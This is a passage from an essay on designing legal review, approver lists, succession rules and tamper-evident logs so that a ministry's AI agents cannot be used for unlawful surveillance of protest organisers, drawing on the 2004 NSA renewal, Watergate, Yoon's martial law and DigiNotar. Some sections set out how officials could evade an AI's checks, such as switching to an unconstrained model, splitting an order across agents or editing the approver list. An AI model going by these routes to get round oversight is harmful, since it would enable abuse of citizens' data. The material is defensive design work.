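| 3 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 41% |

Requiring all five approvals instead of three barely reduces the risk from the superior, but it lets any one reviewer block a lawful search. Adding reviewers doesn't help much either. With nine reviewers and five required approvals, the chance of a corrupt approval is still 2.1 per cent. Keeping five reviewers and halving the chance that a superior can coerce them all lowers it to 1.8 per cent. Independence matters more than numbers here, as it did at Bybit, where all three signers trusted the same altered web page, and at the Northern Bank, where one gang coerced both keyholders.

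These percentages are illustrations, and the formula treats corruption as random. A real attacker would look for the three reviewers with the largest debts or the most to fear. But a panel makes this riskier for him, because he has to approach more people. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of reporting him, he goes unreported 70 per cent of the time when he approaches one, but only 34 per cent when he approaches three.

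The panel can also share a single key. Juels and colleagues split the key that decrypts the votes among the counting officials, so that a corrupt minority can't use it. A signing key can be split the same way, so that any three of the five lawyers can together produce one signature. Outsiders would see that the panel approved but not who took part. This protects lawyers who refused, but makes it harder to prove later who approved an unlawful order.

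### Making reviewers harder to reach

Secure tenure limits a superior's power over a reviewer's career by preventing anyone in the ministry from dismissing her or cutting her pay before a fixed term ends. The protection also has to cover transfers, promotion and the office's budget, because a superior can use these to punish her. If the term can't be renewed, she doesn't need to please whoever would decide on renewal, although she may still want a government job afterwards. Tenure doesn't protect her from kidnappers. It also makes a bribed reviewer harder to remove, so an independent court should be able to remove a reviewer for proven misconduct.

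Placing reviewers in different branches of government is the most direct way to reduce the chance that one superior can coerce them all. Two of the five could come from the ministry's legal office, two from a court and one from an inspector general who answers to parliament. No institution could then approve or block a search alone. The separation is weaker than it looks if one party controls all three institutions, or if all five reviewers rely on the official's description of the facts. It also slows the review and exposes a confidential file to more people.

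Waiting periods work best against a coercer who has to leave. The Northern Bank gang in Belfast held its hostages for roughly a day, during which the hostages had to contact people who might have missed them on the Monday. If the ministry always waited two days between an approval and a search, a gang that knew this would have to plan to hold its hostages for two days, and somebody would be more likely to notice.

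A minister can outwait any delay, so a waiting period helps against a superior only if something happens during it. For example, the gateway could notify the inspector general on the first day, and any reviewer could withdraw her approval until the last day. But a lawful search for a kidnapped child would also have to wait. An emergency route could skip the delay and require four approvals instead of three, but at the rates in the table, one urgent lawful request in twelve would fail. Keeping the threshold at three and having a judge examine every emergency search the next morning may be the better compromise, although the official would already have the data by then.

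Undisclosed assignment hides which reviewers will decide a case. At the Northern Bank trial, the prosecution called knowledge of the keyholders and the rota "an essential prerequisite" for the robbery. Hiding the assignment from colleagues isn't enough. The Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota* reports that the bank manager insisted he hadn't known who the second keyholder was until the gang brought the man to his house.

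Drawing reviewers at random after an order arrives is safer than using a rota, because nobody can leak the panel's names beforehand. If an attacker has corrupted three people in a pool of 30, and those three sit on a fixed panel of five, he controls the panel. If software instead draws five names at random for each order, all three will be on the panel about once in 400 draws, and he would have to corrupt 15 people to have an even chance of a majority. But a refused order must go back to the same panel, or the official could keep resubmitting it until he drew a panel that approved it.

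A strong objection to hiding reviewers' identities is that it makes them less accountable. People whose data the ministry wants can't challenge a reviewer's conflict of interest if they don't know who the reviewer is. A lawyer whose name never appears may also work carelessly, or approve whatever the government asks. Secret panels could protect the state from criticism more than they protect reviewers from threats.

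Most of the benefit, though, comes from hiding the panel members' names from the person who wants the order, and only until the case is over. The ministry could publish the names of everyone in the pool and the panel's written reasons. A registrar at the court could run the draw, exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and keep the record of who was drawn. A judge could see that record at any time, and the people under surveillance could learn the names when they bring a complaint.

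Late disclosure gives less protection to a lawyer who fears her superior, because he can punish her after the case as easily as during it. The court would have to keep her name secret unless there was evidence of misconduct, and the public would have to trust the judges to look for misconduct. Someone who coerces or bribes the registrar also learns the names of everyone on every panel. Two registrars in different institutions could each contribute a random number to the draw, which would stop either from rigging it alone, but either could still leak the result.

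## Going around or replacing the reviewing office

An official who expects the legal office to reject the search for the 400 protest organisers can try to bypass the office. Another lawyer may be willing to sign, or the minister can appoint a new chief legal officer. Nobody has to forge a message or threaten anyone, and every step may be legal. Leaders did such things long before AI, but their human staff could notice, and some staff resigned.

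### The surveillance renewal of March 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some communications without court orders. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days. Each time, Attorney General John Ashcroft, the head of the Justice Department, certified it "as to form and legality". No law required his signature, but the NSA's director took it as assurance that the programme was lawful, and the government cited it in letters to the communications companies whose help it needed.

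Ashcroft's signature rested on little legal review. He first certified the programme on the day he learned of it. The White House decided who could know about it, and until May 2003 it cleared only one lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, whose own superior did not know. Yoo argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires court orders for such surveillance, did not bind the president in this case. His memo left out a clause in the Act that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That clause suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. The Justice Department's inspector general later called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". For two years the White House did not need to go around the office, because it had chosen the reviewer and cut him off from colleagues who might have corrected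 him.

Yoo's successors, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, found that his memos did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. In early March 2004 they told the White House that parts of the programme lacked legal support. The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. Ashcroft fell seriously ill on 4 March, and his deputy, James Comey, took over his powers. Comey refused to support a renewal without changes, although Vice President Dick Cheney warned him that he was risking thousands of lives.

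On the evening of 10 March, White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales and Chief of Staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the renewal for him to sign. Comey had heard they were coming and got there first. Ashcroft told the visitors about his legal concerns. He then said his view didn't matter because he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes.

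Bush signed the renewal the next morning, with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. The new text asserted that the president's powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law. It also stated that the attorney general had previously authorised the same activities. Ashcroft had signed the earlier renewals, but he later wrote that he had misunderstood what some of them covered. The White House was using old approvals, which rested on a wrong description, to support a renewal the Justice Department had just refused. It dropped the statement about previous authorisation from later renewals after Ashcroft complained.

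The government disclosed the change of signatory to the companies. A leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which the digital rights group EFF quotes, describes updated letters naming the president's counsel, "not the Attorney General as with previous authorizations". When the Senate's intelligence committee later considered shielding the companies from lawsuits, it counted this letter with the others as evidence that they had acted in good faith. Congress granted the protection in 2008, and it covered the companies whichever official had signed.

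Gonzales defended the renewal by arguing that the president had settled the law for the whole executive branch and that the Justice Department should not contradict him. This argument has some merit, since the president is elected, the department's lawyers advise him, and no statute gave the attorney general a veto. Goldsmith himself concluded that the president's decision bound everyone in the executive branch, including Comey. But the president's power to overrule his legal advisers does not let him overrule Congress, and Comey objected that the programme relied on the president's claim that he could set aside an act of Congress.

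The officials who had to carry out the order changed the outcome. FBI director Robert Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the programme and told Bush that a presidential order alone could not settle whether the FBI's conduct was legal. Comey, Mueller and several others were ready to resign. On 17 March Bush decided to modify some of the activities and stop others. EFF notes that the NSA had a week to stop its bulk collection of internet metadata, the records of who contacted whom. In July a surveillance court judge allowed that collection to resume, with restrictions. The White House might therefore have got much of what it wanted by asking an independent reviewer first.

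An AI that accepted any senior government lawyer's signature would have continued the collection on 11 March, and it could not have threatened to resign.

### Replacing officials until one complies

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, who was insisting that the White House comply with a court order. A Justice Department regulation allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties", and the government did not allege any. Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than fire Cox, and Nixon fired Deputy Attorney General William Ruckelshaus for also refusing. Robert Bork, who was next in line, became acting attorney general and fired Cox the same day.

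Three days later Bork revoked the regulation, and within three weeks he reissued it almost word for word. In *Nader v. Bork*, the federal judge Gesell (1973) called this "simply a ruse". He held that the dismissal was illegal because a regulation binds the department that issued it, and that the revocation was arbitrary and had no effect. The ruling came 25 days after the dismissal. By then Cox had returned to Harvard and a new special prosecutor was at work, so the ruling did not reinstate Cox.

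Persistence works against officials as it does against a tired reviewer. If each official has an independent 30 per cent chance of complying, a president who stops after one refusal succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and one who is willing to go through ten officials succeeds 97 per cent of the time. In practice, the public backlash against each dismissal limits the number. Congress began considering Nixon's impeachment partly because of this one.

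The reissued regulation made one addition, that the special prosecutor could not be dismissed, even for extraordinary improprieties, unless the president determined that a "consensus" of certain congressional leaders agreed. This brought in people the president could not replace, but its wording left the president to report what they thought. An AI system that needs a second body's consent should get it from that body, not from the person the rule restrains.

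A rule that one department can repeal gives little protection from the head of that department. Forethought makes this point about the United States, where only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons. If the ministry's escalation rule is a line in its own AI policy, the minister can delete the line before giving the order.

### The removal of military lawyers in 2025

In February 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He said they were not well suited to the job, and that he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to a commander in chief's orders. Senator Jack Reed replied that someone who meant to break the law would start by getting rid of the lawyers.

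Outsiders have trouble telling whether a superior removed a lawyer for bad advice or for unwelcome advice. A lawyer who delays lawful operations with weak objections is a problem, and a government is entitled to advisers it trusts. But any lawyer who can stop an unlawful order is also an obstacle to a superior who wants it carried out. US law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but the lawyers can still lose their posts.

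Officers who no longer trust the legal review have to judge an order themselves, with weak legal authority to do so. Maurer, in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, quotes an 1827 Supreme Court ruling that subordinate officers have no right to review the president's decision. He proposes a narrow "safe harbor" in statute for senior commanders who resist an order to use force at home in ways that threaten constitutional rights. The engineers who run a ministry's AI would need similar protection, since one of them may have to refuse to add a new chief lawyer's key to the system.

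### Spoken orders and a half-called cabinet

A leader can also avoid review by never writing the order down. Several South Korean commanders testified that Yoon telephoned them on the night of 3 December 2024 and wanted lawmakers dragged out of the National Assembly. Yoon denied it, but when the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it accepted that he had given such orders. A legal office cannot review a call it knows nothing about. An officer who has doubts can ask only the caller, and afterwards there is no text to show a court.

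South Korea's president must let the cabinet deliberate before declaring martial law. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's conviction for infringing cabinet members' right to deliberate, the International Center for Transitional Justice (2026) reports. A lower court had partly cleared him because two ministers had been invited but did not attend. The Seoul High Court reversed that acquittal in April, according to WYSU (2026), a US public radio station. In September the same court acquitted him of perjury over his claim that he had intended to hold a cabinet meeting. *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the judges thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements.

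The two rulings are compatible because a leader can aim for the legal minimum and still deprive some members of their say. When a rule sets only a minimum number of attendees, the person who calls the meeting can choose who reviews the plan. Attending did not clear a minister of blame. An appeals court sentenced former prime minister Han Duck-soo to 15 years in prison in May, and Arab News' *South Korea appeals court cuts jail term for ex-PM Han* (2026) reports that the judge cited his failure to prevent Yoon's actions.

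The courts have also found that Yoon tried to create the emergency. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced him to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones to Pyongyang in October 2024. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), he aimed to provoke North Korea and so obtain a pretext for martial law. If North Korea had attacked, a reviewer who didn't know about the drones could have honestly agreed that the country was in danger. Yoon has appealed his life sentence for leading an insurrection, but the seven-year sentence that the Supreme Court upheld is final.

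### How the same methods work on AI

If the ministry's AI needs "confirmation from a government lawyer", the minister's personal adviser can give it, as Gonzales did. The signature is genuine, and the adviser may outrank the legal office. The rule must therefore name the office that decides each kind of question, and confirmation from a higher-ranking official must not count as a substitute.

An official can also hand the work to a second AI that has no duty to ask for confirmation. This is far easier than replacing people. Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general in one evening, and the newspapers reported it the next morning. Switching a task from one model to another may take a single change in a settings file, and the first model has no colleagues to tell. The ministry might also have a good excuse, such as that the second model is cheaper or faster.

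An AI can also receive spoken orders, when an official dictates a request to a voice assistant or tells a technician what to type. The Austrian rule on written orders is a good model for these cases. The system can write down the request with the official's name on it, ask the official to sign it, and treat the request as withdrawn if the official does not sign.

Splitting an order among several agents is the hardest of these methods to notice. One agent might handle anonymous location data, another the names of telephone subscribers, and a third the membership of political groups. Each task looks like routine administration, and a lawyer who reviewed any of them alone might rightly approve it. The results reveal where named protest organisers were only when they are combined. Even an agent that knew the law perfectly could have nothing to question, because the combination is what makes the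 work illegal and no agent sees it.

Human offices have the same weakness, but clerks talk to each other, and one who sees all three files may become suspicious. Agents that start each task with no memory of earlier tasks will not become suspicious unless somebody builds a way for them to compare their work.

### Putting the check where the data is

The signature check on the location database is also the most reliable remedy for a second AI, because it applies to any model or person making a request, including an agent that was never told about the duty to escalate. The duty is still useful because the AI may notice something odd that a fixed rule misses.

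Forethought similarly proposes that several parties should have to authorise the use of autonomous weapons. It also suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. This limit would help even if every reviewer failed, because a corrupt approval would put less force into use.

A ministry that can't get location histories from its own database might buy them from a commercial data broker, a loophole Forethought says lawmakers should close. The ministry could also restore a backup copy on a computer without the check. Encrypting the histories would prevent this if a court held the decryption keys and released them only for an approved order. Ordinary police work would then depend on the court's equipment, and a breakdown could delay an urgent search.

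Review of combined effects needs a way to follow data from one task to the next. Each dataset can carry labels for what it contains, such as "location", "identity" or "political association". When an agent combines two datasets, the result gets the labels of both:

labels(A combined with B) = labels(A) ∪ labels(B)

The ministry can then require the legal office's approval for any result that carries all three labels, regardless of how many agents contributed or whether they knew of each other. Because the rule applies to the result, an official cannot avoid it by dividing the work differently.

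Twenty datasets allow 2²⁰ − 21 = 1,048,555 combinations of two or more, which is too many to review in advance. With labels, the software has to examine only the combinations that somebody actually makes.

Labels accumulate. After a few months of ordinary work, half the ministry's files may carry every label, and the legal office would be overwhelmed by requests about harmless statistics. The ministry therefore needs a way to remove a label, for instance when an agent reduces a list of people to a count. But whoever can remove labels can also hide a search, so the ministry should treat removing a label as seriously as granting an approval. Labels are also lost when an official prints three lists and compares them by hand.

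Splitting within a single order is easier to handle. If the AI delegates parts of its work to other agents, each part can carry the original order's identifier, so the reviewer can see all the parts together. When separate orders go to separate agents, someone outside the ministry has to examine them together. Forethought recommends software that automatically flags suspicious AI behaviour to bodies such as a surveillance court or a legislative committee. It argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than people because AI systems leave records that other AI systems can examine. That is plausible for tasks the ministry runs through its own agents, but a program that searches for patterns of political surveillance would itself need access to very sensitive files.

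### Who controls the list of approvers

The database identifies the legal office by its public key, which it looks up in a list. Anyone who can edit that list can appoint a reviewer without the minister's signature. The list may be the most valuable target in the system, and in many organisations one administrator could change it in a minute.

A safer procedure would treat a change to the list as a public act:

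1. The ministry proposes a new key and states whose it is, which office it belongs to and what it may approve.
2. Two of three bodies must sign the proposal: the ministry, a court, and an inspector who answers to parliament.
3. The software notifies all three, along with the reviewers already on the list.
4. The new key becomes valid after 14 days unless the court suspends the change.
5. The database accepts the new list only if its version number is higher than the last one's.

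The version number prevents anyone from reinstalling an old list that still contains a former reviewer. Lists should also expire, perhaps every day, so that nobody can keep using a withdrawn key by blocking delivery of the new list. The three keys that sign the list need the same protection as the list itself, because a ministry administrator with copies of all three could sign a new list alone.

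Removing an approver is often too urgent for the two-week wait that is acceptable when adding one. If a thief has taken a lawyer's signing device, the key must be invalidated at once, along with any approval signed with it that the database has not yet carried out. Any one of the three bodies should therefore be able to suspend a key without the others' agreement. When a lawyer retires normally, nobody doubts their past decisions, so approvals from their last weeks in office can remain valid until they expire.

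Quick suspension is also dangerous, since the minister could suspend honest reviewers until the compliant ones have a majority. Suppose two of five reviewers would approve the unlawful search and three would refuse. If the rule requires a majority of those in office, the search is blocked. But if the minister then suspends two of the three honest reviewers, the two compliant ones are a majority of the remaining three, and the search goes ahead.

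A fixed threshold prevents this. If the rule always requires three approvals, the two compliant reviewers still need the last honest one to approve, and suspending that reviewer too would leave them permanently one vote short. Removing reviewers can then only make approval harder. But a minister who dislikes oversight altogether could suspend reviewers to stop lawful searches, so a suspension should lapse after a few days unless a court confirms it.

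The delay is also a problem when an entire office is lost at once, for example in an attack on the building. So the list should name substitutes from the start, with keys that the bodies have already approved and that work only when the regular reviewers are unavailable.

### Rules for succession

A line of succession says who holds an office when its head is ill, absent or dismissed. The same statute, section 508 of title 28 of the US Code, set that line in both American cases. In 2004 it gave Comey the powers of the sick attorney general, Ashcroft, who could point to Comey when Gonzales and Card asked for a signature. In 1973 Bork cited it in the letter that dismissed Cox. The statute established who was in charge both times, but it protected the review only when the deputy was willing to resist.

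People can also use uncertainty about succession as an excuse. Card told Mueller that when he and Gonzales went to the hospital, they had not known that Comey was acting attorney general. But a 5 March memo on that subject listed Gonzales as a recipient. If the database holds a current list of who may act for the office, a visitor cannot use a document obtained at the previous head's sickbed, whether or not the visitor knew that someone else was in charge.

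An acting head needs only enough power to keep the office running. A sensible rule would let an acting head refuse orders, withdraw approvals and decide new routine cases, but not approve anything the previous head had refused or was still considering. Under this rule, there would have been no point in promoting Bork.

### A lawful appointment for an unlawful purpose

Suppose the chief legal officer refuses to approve the search for the 400 organisers. The minister lawfully dismisses her and appoints a successor who has privately promised to approve it. The appointment is valid, so the three bodies have no ground to reject the new key, and once the 14 days pass, the successor signs. The approval is dishonest, but it comes from the right person and covers the right order.

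An AI can't settle this by judging motives. Ministers change lawyers for many reasons, and the AI can't see any of them directly. Timing is weak evidence of motive, because every new appointee decides something soon after arriving. An AI that refused to recognise officials it suspected would also be claiming a power over appointments that no constitution gives it.

A better rule applies to the order rather than the person. Once the office has refused an order, the refusal stands until a second body, such as a court, agrees to lift it. The gateway can recognise the order by its fields, and the labels can identify a reworded version that would produce the same result. The new chief legal officer keeps all the ordinary powers of the post, but the minister no longer has a reason to make this particular appointment.

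A good argument against giving the first answer such weight is that the first lawyer may have been wrong. A government that wins an election may also legitimately want lawyers who read the law differently. In 2004 the new lawyers, Goldsmith and Philbin, corrected Yoo. A rule that made every earlier decision binding would have kept Yoo's approvals in place.

A successor should be able to withdraw an approval alone, as Goldsmith in effect tried to do, but should need a second body's agreement to turn a refusal into an approval. This makes sense for surveillance, arrests and force, where acting wrongly is usually worse than waiting. It would be a bad rule where the refusal does the harm. For example, if the order is to release a prisoner whose sentence has ended, an earlier lawyer's refusal should have no special protection.

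The rule also fails if the minister appoints a compliant lawyer before anybody has drafted the order. The lawyer then has no earlier refusal to inherit and will approve the order. Only reviewers from outside the ministry can help in that case. The ministry could require a court's approval as well as the legal office's for any search that targets people because of their political activity. A minister who wanted to appoint compliant people to both would need more time and more allies, and would have to make more appointments in public.

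### Two people who both claim the office

Suppose the chief legal officer says her dismissal was illegal and refuses to leave, while the minister's new appointee claims the same office. Each has a signing device, a letter and an argument for holding the office. The dismissed officer may be right, since a court did find Cox's dismissal illegal, but that ruling took more than three weeks, and the database has to accept or reject each signature today.

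| Rule during the dispute | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Accept the person on the newest list | An unlawful dismissal takes effect at once |
| Accept the previous holder | An official whom the minister lawfully dismissed keeps the power to approve |
| Accept either | Whoever wants the order can pick the more willing claimant |
| Accept only what both approve | Lawful orders wait whenever the two disagree |

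Accepting either claimant's signature alone is the worst choice. If the new appointee would approve the unlawful search with probability 0.9 and the old officer with probability 0.1, and they decide independently, at least one of them approves it 91 per cent of the time, while both approve it only 9 per cent of the time. When both sign, the dispute doesn't affect that order, because the rightful holder has approved it, whichever claimant that is. Each claimant should also be able to withdraw an approval or report a stolen key without the other's agreement.

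This gives people a reason to invent disputes, because anyone could freeze the office and stop every investigation by claiming to run it. The database should therefore recognise a dispute only if the claimant was on the last undisputed list, or if a court has accepted the case for a hearing. The court can appoint a temporary reviewer for urgent matters, so that the search for a kidnapped child does not depend on two rivals agreeing.

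Neither the AI nor the database should try to decide who is right. The answer may depend on constitutional law, disputed facts, or a vote that parliament has yet to hold. Control of the building, the website or the administrator's password is not evidence of who is right, since a usurper would take those first. The system can follow a court's ruling if it arrives through the court's own connection and is signed with the court's key.

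The same method fails when the dispute extends to the courts, for example when a president dismisses the judges and appoints others who endorse the dismissal. Two rival courts would each sign an order recognising its own side. The last undisputed list still identifies the judges everyone accepted before the crisis, which is a reason to have several institutions keep copies of it, some beyond the government's reach. But relying on that list forever would prevent anyone from being replaced after a real constitutional change, and no software can distinguish such a change from a coup.

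The ministry can decide in advance how much work has to stop. Pensions, hospital payments and weather warnings don't need the legal office's approval, so they should continue whichever claimant is right. Only orders that require its approval, such as the search for the 400 organisers, would have to wait.

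## Keeping a record of approvals that cannot be secretly altered

Whichever claimant is found to hold the office, a court will later need to know who approved which order, and when. An administrator who can edit the ministry's log could delete the legal office's refusal to search for the 400 protest organisers, or insert an approval dated a week before the search. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes, but it doesn't prevent them, because whoever controls the disk can wipe it.

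### The DigiNotar breach

Web browsers came to depend on such logs after a break-in in 2011. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. Browsers trust several hundred organisations, called certificate authorities, to issue certificates, and any of them can issue one for any website.

*Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report on its investigation of the break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, describes how an intruder entered the company's network in June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed nine days later and revoked the rogue certificates it knew of, but it missed one for Google. Somebody used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

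DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and investigators found signs of tampering. Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out more, because the absence of suspicious log entries did not prove that no others had been issued. Every DigiNotar certificate therefore became worthless, including those of the Dutch government. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* reports that this stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars and from clearing customs electronically. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. If somebody tampered with the ministry's log in the same way, a court might have to doubt every approval in it, including the genuine ones.

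### Chained hashes

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose entry 1 is the AI's question, entry 2 is the legal office's refusal, and entry 3 is an approval from the office's new head. If an administrator rewrites the refusal as an approval, h₂ and every later hash change. The administrator can recompute all of these hashes so that the new chain looks consistent. The change can then be detected only if somebody outside the ministry kept a hash from before the change. An inspector who wrote down h₃ on Monday will find on Friday that the log no longer produces it. The inspector can also spot a backdated approval, because Monday's hash doesn't cover an entry added on Friday, whatever date the entry carries.

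Checking a long chain is slow because the inspector has to work through every step between an old entry and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a log with 80 million events, where proving that one of them is present might take 800 megabytes of data. Their log, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

### Merkle trees

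A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes neighbouring results together, leaving four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. Let h₁₋₄ be the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, and so on.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈. The inspector then makes four calculations:

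1. Hash entry 3 to get h₃.
2. Hash h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₋₄.
3. Hash h₁₋₂ and h₃₋₄ together to get h₁₋₄.
4. Hash h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈ together to get the root, and compare it with the root that the operator has signed.

If entry 3 had any other text, the result would not match. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and each added level doubles the number of entries. A log of about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) has 20 such levels, so its proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In a hash chain of that length, a proof for the first entry would need over a million hashes, about 34 megabytes.

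The inspector also has to know that the log has only grown. Suppose the inspector saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight:

old root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆)

new root = H(h₁₋₄, H(h₅₋₆, h₇₋₈))

The operator supplies h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈. If the first two yield the old root and all three yield the new one, the first six entries are unchanged. If an administrator had rewritten the refusal in entry 2, h₁₋₄ would have changed, and the operator could not find hashes that yield both roots. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, states that such a proof never needs more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for the million-entry log.

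### How Certificate Transparency works

Engineers at Google responded to break-ins like DigiNotar's with Certificate Transparency, which puts website certificates into public logs built on Merkle trees:

1. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
3. Browsers reject a certificate that arrives without enough of these timestamps.
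4. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't ask for.

The logs contain both good and bad certificates, and domain owners are responsible for objecting to the bad ones. Under this system, whoever held the rogue Google certificate could have used it only after submitting it to logs where Google could find it.

The timestamp is a compromise. Laurie recounts that the designers first wanted each certificate to carry a full inclusion proof, but certificate authorities would not accept a wait that could occasionally last hours or days. As a result, a rogue certificate can circulate for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone can find it in a log. Most of the ministry's searches can wait, so its database can require the inclusion proof itself. Website certificates may be moving in the same direction. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes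 a new type of certificate that is little more than an inclusion proof, so nobody can issue one without logging it. Google is testing these certificates on real traffic and plans to introduce them in stages during 2027.

A public log helps expose unauthorized entries only if someone checks it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare runs certificate logs, yet it learned of the problem from outsiders. According to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, the company admitted that its alerts had missed this kind of certificate, and that its filtering would have been too weak even if the alerts had worked.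 Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused the certificates.

### False entries, missing entries and split logs

A Merkle tree preserves whatever somebody wrote, true or not. The inspector can prove that an approval is old, but not that the lawyer gave it freely or knew the facts.

Somebody can also keep an approval out of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, aims to let outsiders detect any change, deletion or reordering of recorded events, but it explicitly does not promise that every event reaches the recorder. For approvals, the ministry can close this gap at the database, which already checks the legal office's signature. The database can also require proof that the approval is in the current log before it executes a request. It would then reject any approval that the official kept off the record.

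This doesn't work for refusals, because nobody needs a logged refusal to run a search. An official who plans to try another lawyer has a strong incentive to discard the first one's refusal, and without a record of it, nobody can enforce the rule that a refusal stands until a second body lifts it. The gateway should therefore log the AI's question before sending it to the legal office, and the database should accept only approvals that refer to a logged question. If an answer goes missing, the inspector will see the unanswered question and can ask the lawyer what happened. The official can still ask a lawyer informally first and submit the order only if the lawyer seems likely to approve it.

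A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. The ministry could give the database a log that contains the approval and the inspector one that doesn't. Both logs would pass every test of inclusion and growth. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their specification and accept that users must, for now, trust the operator not to keep two logs.

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains why a split log is still hard to maintain. Once the inspector has saved a root from the false log, the operator can never switch the inspector to the true one, because no proof of growth connects them. The operator has to keep both versions going indefinitely and always show each party the same one. If the inspector ever compares roots with the database, the deception is exposed, and the operator's signatures on two incompatible roots are the evidence.

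### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that routinely makes this comparison. It keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking the proof that the log has grown from the old one. The database accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2016) describes a prototype in which more than 8,000 witnesses jointly signed a statement in under two seconds. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts the method for records of what AI agents have done.

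The number of required signatures affects how many dishonest witnesses it takes to split the log. If k of n witnesses must sign, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members, and the log can be split only if all the shared members sign both versions. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. If the database requires four signatures, it takes three dishonest witnesses, but the absence of any two witnesses would stop all new approvals.

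This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses don't all answer to the same people. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians. However, a single team is responsible for the whole network, and transparency.dev wants more independent operators to join.

Witnesses for the ministry's log could sit in a court, an inspector general's office and a legislative committee. They see only hashes, so they don't need security clearance. A bar association, a university or an opposition party could therefore also serve, which makes it much easier to find five witnesses whom no minister controls.

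Reading the entries is a separate job that requires clearance, so fewer bodies can do it. A court can order the ministry to stop, but usually only after somebody brings a case. An inspector general can go looking for abuses, but in some countries the head of government can dismiss one who finds them. A minister cannot easily remove a committee of legislators, but the minister's party may hold a majority on it. The three seem most likely to fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to give them all access.

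### Sealed entries

Website owners can protect themselves because certificate logs are public, but the 400 organisers can't look for their names in a secret log, and publishing the names would warn genuine suspects. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses this conflict for US surveillance orders, which judges often seal. Google received 27,850 requests for user data from US law enforcement in 2016, a figure known only because the company chose to publish it. Judges also forget to unseal orders when the time comes. Forgery is a real danger too. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year.

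In this design, a judge who issues an order publishes a commitment to it, a string that hides the order but can't later be matched to a different one. A simple commitment is a hash of the order combined with a long random number. Without the random number, a reader could hash a guess such as "search for this person under warrant 118" and see whether it matched. The public learns that an order exists and when its seal expires. On that date the judge publishes the order and the random number, and anyone can check them against the commitment.

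If only the ministry holds the text and the random number, it can destroy them and leave the public with a string that nobody can open. The court should therefore receive a copy of both before the database acts. The existence of an entry can also reveal information. Frankle and colleagues note that in an area with little crime, a gang might change its behaviour if it learned that a local judge had approved any surveillance. To keep outsiders from counting the orders, the ministry could publish only the log's root, once a day. The witnesses could still check that entries have only been added.

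Frankle and colleagues add zero-knowledge arguments, which prove a statement without revealing anything else. The police could show that their request to a company matches an order a judge has committed to, without disclosing either document. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes related cryptography for laws the government keeps secret. But if the police and the company collude and post nothing, the system can't detect it. Frankle and colleagues then rely on a judge to ask for the log entries when the data turns up as evidence. The location histories of protest organisers might never reach a courtroom, so in the ministry's case it matters more that the database rejects unlogged approvals.

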